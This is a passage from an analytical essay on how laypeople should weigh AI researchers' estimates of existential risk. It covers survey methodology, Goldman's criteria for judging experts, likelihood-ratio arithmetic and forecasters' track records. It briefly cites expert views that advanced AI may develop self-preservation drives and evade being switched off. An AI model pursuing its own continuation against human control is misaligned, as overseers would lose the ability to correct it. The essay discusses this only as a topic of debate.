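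He was right about the question on long-run effects, and anyone who quotes the 38 per cent should state the assumption. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment do not contain it, and larger shares of respondents, from 41 to 51 per cent, put the chance of those outcomes at 10 per cent or more, so the assumption cannot explain the high numbers. Dietterich's refusal is also an example of a person's opinion affecting whether they respond.

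Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, complaining that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. The control question names one in broad terms, and it drew the highest answers of all. But this hardly answers his complaint, because a mechanism that respondents read about but need not examine may make a disaster easier to picture without giving them a better reason to expect it.

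Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who was not a speaker in the debate, criticised the choice of venues because it left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers, and she suspected that those who do are more junior. Judging by the citation counts, she seems to have been right that respondents were more junior. But Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave for an extremely bad outcome.

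AI Impacts' funding also drew suspicion. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the results, but funders can still influence which surveys exist. A different funder might have paid for one focused on discrimination or privacy.

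### Whether 5 per cent means 5 per cent

People who rarely work with probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean only that something is unlikely. A 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues offers some support for this. College graduates in the study gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

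Grace doubts that the AI researchers had such tiny probabilities in mind. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or far more, and it would be odd if all those answers were confused attempts to express a tiny figure. She adds that she knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared, and that it is unclear which of the two sets of answers would be more reliable.

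Her first point is a good argument against the idea that an answer of 5 per cent means one in a million. It is weaker evidence that 5 per cent differs firmly from 1 or 2 per cent. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that seemingly minor changes in wording can change answers a great deal, and that experts on a technology often forecast badly. Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, and she thinks extinction's share may be low.

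Grace's best evidence that worried people did not skew the result comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and had discussed them a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI, so Grace can fairly conclude that committed worriers did not produce the median.

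The same result makes the median weaker evidence of expert judgement. If people who have hardly thought about a danger give the same figure as their colleagues, the figure depends little on having studied the danger. This supports Dietterich, who told Scientific American that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher odds. Study may have given them reasons for concern, or people who were already concerned may have been more inclined to study it. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

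## When expert concern should change a layperson's mind

Even if the survey medians don't reflect careful study, the researchers' worry may still be evidence of danger. The best argument for deferring to it is this:

1. Many well-informed people think there is a non-negligible chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. When the possible loss is that large, even a small chance of it is a good reason to act.
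3. Anyone who confidently denies the danger therefore needs strong grounds, and a layperson who can't judge the technical arguments doesn't have them.
4. So a layperson should take the risk seriously and support work to reduce it.

The best argument against deference is this:

1. Skill at building AI is not skill at forecasting what AI will do to the world.
2. Experts who are equally good at building it disagree about the danger.
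3. Repeating a guess adds no evidence for it.
4. So a layperson should not adopt a probability of 5 or 10 per cent because many experts have named one.

A person can accept both conclusions, since a risk can deserve investigation even when nobody knows how large it is. Many experts seem to think something like this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements.

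The exact probability matters more for some proposals than for others. AI safety research costs little compared with the loss it might prevent, so the case for it is almost as strong at 1 per cent as at 10. A long halt to AI development would mean giving up far more, including the benefits that Mitchell feared losing, so anyone deciding whether to support one has good reason to ask where the 10 per cent figure came from.

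People who put the risk close to zero need the strongest grounds for their view. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun compared the risk on stage to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Suppose a listener is 99 per cent sure that LeCun is right, but leaves a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is 5 per cent. The listener's overall estimate is then about one in 2,000, which is 50,000 times the asteroid figure. To stay near one in 100 million, the listener would need almost total confidence in LeCun's reasoning. However, the example assumes the 5 per cent figure and gives no evidence for it.

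*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no historical record of such catastrophes to draw on. Each estimate combines one person's views on how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He thought these would help the novice choose in some cases but not in others.

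Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because a practised debater can give them too. This test is hard to apply to the Toronto debate. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent machine would not misread what people want. One reader of von Wendt's post thought her opponents had failed to reply that the machine might understand and not care. But in Video Highlight's digest, a speaker argues that it is naive to expect a smarter machine to care about people. A listener would need some knowledge of the subject to recognise this as a reply to Mitchell, and might otherwise think her point went unanswered.

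Credentials don't help a layperson much either, since Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that established experts think someone has mastered a field's accepted facts and methods. Both men helped invent the methods of deep learning, but there are no accepted methods for forecasting human extinction.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. So funding can matter even where people are trying to be scientific. But checking experts' interests helps most when only one side has something to gain. LeCun worked for Meta and Tegmark led an institute that campaigned on the danger, so it gives a listener little help with this debate. Goldman also warns that a whole research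 community may exaggerate its findings to attract money, in which case a novice will hear the same bias from everyone in it.

The CAIS Statement and the surveys encourage people to judge expert concern by how many experts agree. Goldman objects to relying on the number of people who agree, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers repeat it, even if the guru is usually right.

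### How much a second expert adds

Goldman proves this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an example with invented numbers, a listener who has not yet heard from any expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI poses a serious existential risk. The listener then learns that a well-informed expert is alarmed, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an expert would be alarmed if the risk were serious and a 30 per cent chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2.

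To update, the listener turns the probability into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 4, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33 per cent.

| What the listener has heard | Ratio for the latest opinion | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from experts | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One worried expert | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
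| One worried expert and a follower who repeats the worry | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Two worried experts who judged independently | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent worried experts and one informed dissenter | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The follower's ratio is 1 because the follower would agree with the expert whether or not the expert was right. The ratio is still 1 if the follower adopts the expert's view only 80 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same when the view is true and when it is false. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the expert when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong.

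Real experts usually fall somewhere in between. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who know each other's arguments, but each can also spot a mistake in them. If Bengio had a 90 per cent chance of sharing Hinton's alarm when it was justified and a 60 per cent chance when it was not, his agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would raise the listener's probability that the alarm is justified from 33 to 43 per cent. Goldman allows for this, since a person who starts from someone else's reasons can still look for flaws in them and would have changed their mind if they had found one.

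Treating every signature as independent gives absurd results. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each signature, ten signatures on the CAIS Statement would take the listener from 20 per cent to 99.6 per cent, and more than 350 people signed on the first day. The signatories didn't judge independently, so most of the later signatures should have ratios much closer to 1.

Dissent works the same way. In the table, the dissenter is half as likely to dismiss the risk if it is serious as if it is not, so one dissenter cancels one worried expert. A second independent dissenter would bring the listener back to 20 per cent. Neither LeCun nor Mitchell is following the other's lead, and agreement reached for different reasons is normally more persuasive, but their reasons conflict. Mitchell relied on superhuman AI being far off, while LeCun thought it possible in the foreseeable future and expected engineers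 to make it safe. If LeCun is right about the timing, Mitchell loses her main reason for dismissing the risk.

The result also depends heavily on the listener's starting estimate. A listener who begins at 1 per cent reaches only 2 per cent after hearing one worried expert and about 4 per cent after hearing two independent ones. That may justify research, but the listener will still not think catastrophe is likely. The starting estimate must not already include the experts' views. Someone who began at 20 per cent because Hinton was worried cannot count his worry again.

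### Forecasting records

Goldman thought that an expert's past success might be a novice's best evidence for trusting them. His example is a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Most people today can't work out whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that the astronomer knows something they don't.

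A layperson can't judge experts by how their forecasts about extinction turn out. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, and a forecast that humanity will survive the century will take decades to confirm, too late to be useful. A layperson can only look at how experts have done on related questions.

Mitchell pointed out that people in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines. That track record is a good reason to distrust confident timetables. But her opponents did not make those predictions, and the people who did knew nothing of modern language models. According to Video Highlight, one of the speakers pointed out in reply that AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake, since GPT-4's abilities had surprised many of them. Errors in both directions undermine Mitchell's own confidence that superhuman AI was far away.

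The AI Impacts surveys show how quickly researchers' forecasts can move. In summer 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. By October 2023, Grace and colleagues report, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and it was sensible for researchers to change their minds after seeing it. But if one eventful year could move the date by 13 years, the 2060 forecast can't have been very firm.

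The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance in a given year put it 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2116, almost 70 years later than the 2047 date for every task, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

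The debaters' own predictions have a mixed record so far. LeCun made the clearest one. In his interview with The Hub, he bet that the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, which produces text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. He will probably lose the bet. In December 2026, with eighteen months to go, the strongest public systems are still language models. They reason and plan much better than they did in 2023, but developers achieved this by training language models further rather than abandoning them.

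Bengio told The Hub that the systems of 2023 lacked deliberate reasoning and that researchers might need a few years or decades to supply it. Much of that ability came within a few years. Von Wendt's table lists Bengio as expecting superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Tegmark was reporting other people's views when he said that many expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. Both deadlines have passed, and no public system yet outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time. She has been right about AI as a whole so far, but it has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than her remarks suggested.

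Bengio has predicted AI capabilities best of the four debaters, but that doesn't make him right about catastrophe. A physicist who correctly predicted in 1939 that an atomic bomb would work had no special insight into whether governments would fight a nuclear war. Whether superhuman AI ends in disaster depends on whether its goals can be controlled, who uses it, and how governments and companies react to early accidents. A record of predicting what machines can do doesn't test a person's judgment about any of these. It does matter for arguments that depend on timing. Rapid progress weakens Mitchell's case, which depended on superhuman AI being far off, much more than it weakens LeCun's belief that engineers will keep it safe.

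### Better ways to collect expert judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to separate knowledge of a subject from skill at forecasting. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists on various global risks exchanged arguments for months with "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events. Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The discussions did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

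The superforecasters' track record is a reason to side with them, but they earned it mostly on questions that events settled within a year or two, and they have since done badly on AI. They gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The specialists gave 8.6 per cent, which was better but still low. In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical study each other's reasons for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

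The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on each danger and describes where experts disagree, including on how likely people are to lose control of AI, without combining their views into one probability. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which Bengio chaired, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report is more useful than a survey median to laypeople who want to know why the risk deserves investigation, but it won't help them judge whether 5 per cent is right. Readers who think Bengio is biased may be put off by his role, but they can check the studies behind a particular claim.

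Field asked experts what they believed about AI and how worried they were, and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, only 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

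Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true, but people who already fear AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. One idea in that research, instrumental convergence, is that staying in existence would be useful to machines with very different goals. Experts who knew about it were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.23 that accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field also overstates experts' ignorance in the abstract, which gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

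Only about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part in the survey. About ten of them, or 9 per cent, were safety researchers. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the work, so their answers are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general believe.

Field also tested whether reading about the danger would change experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor AI that outperforms human scientists. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their views barely changed whichever passage they read.
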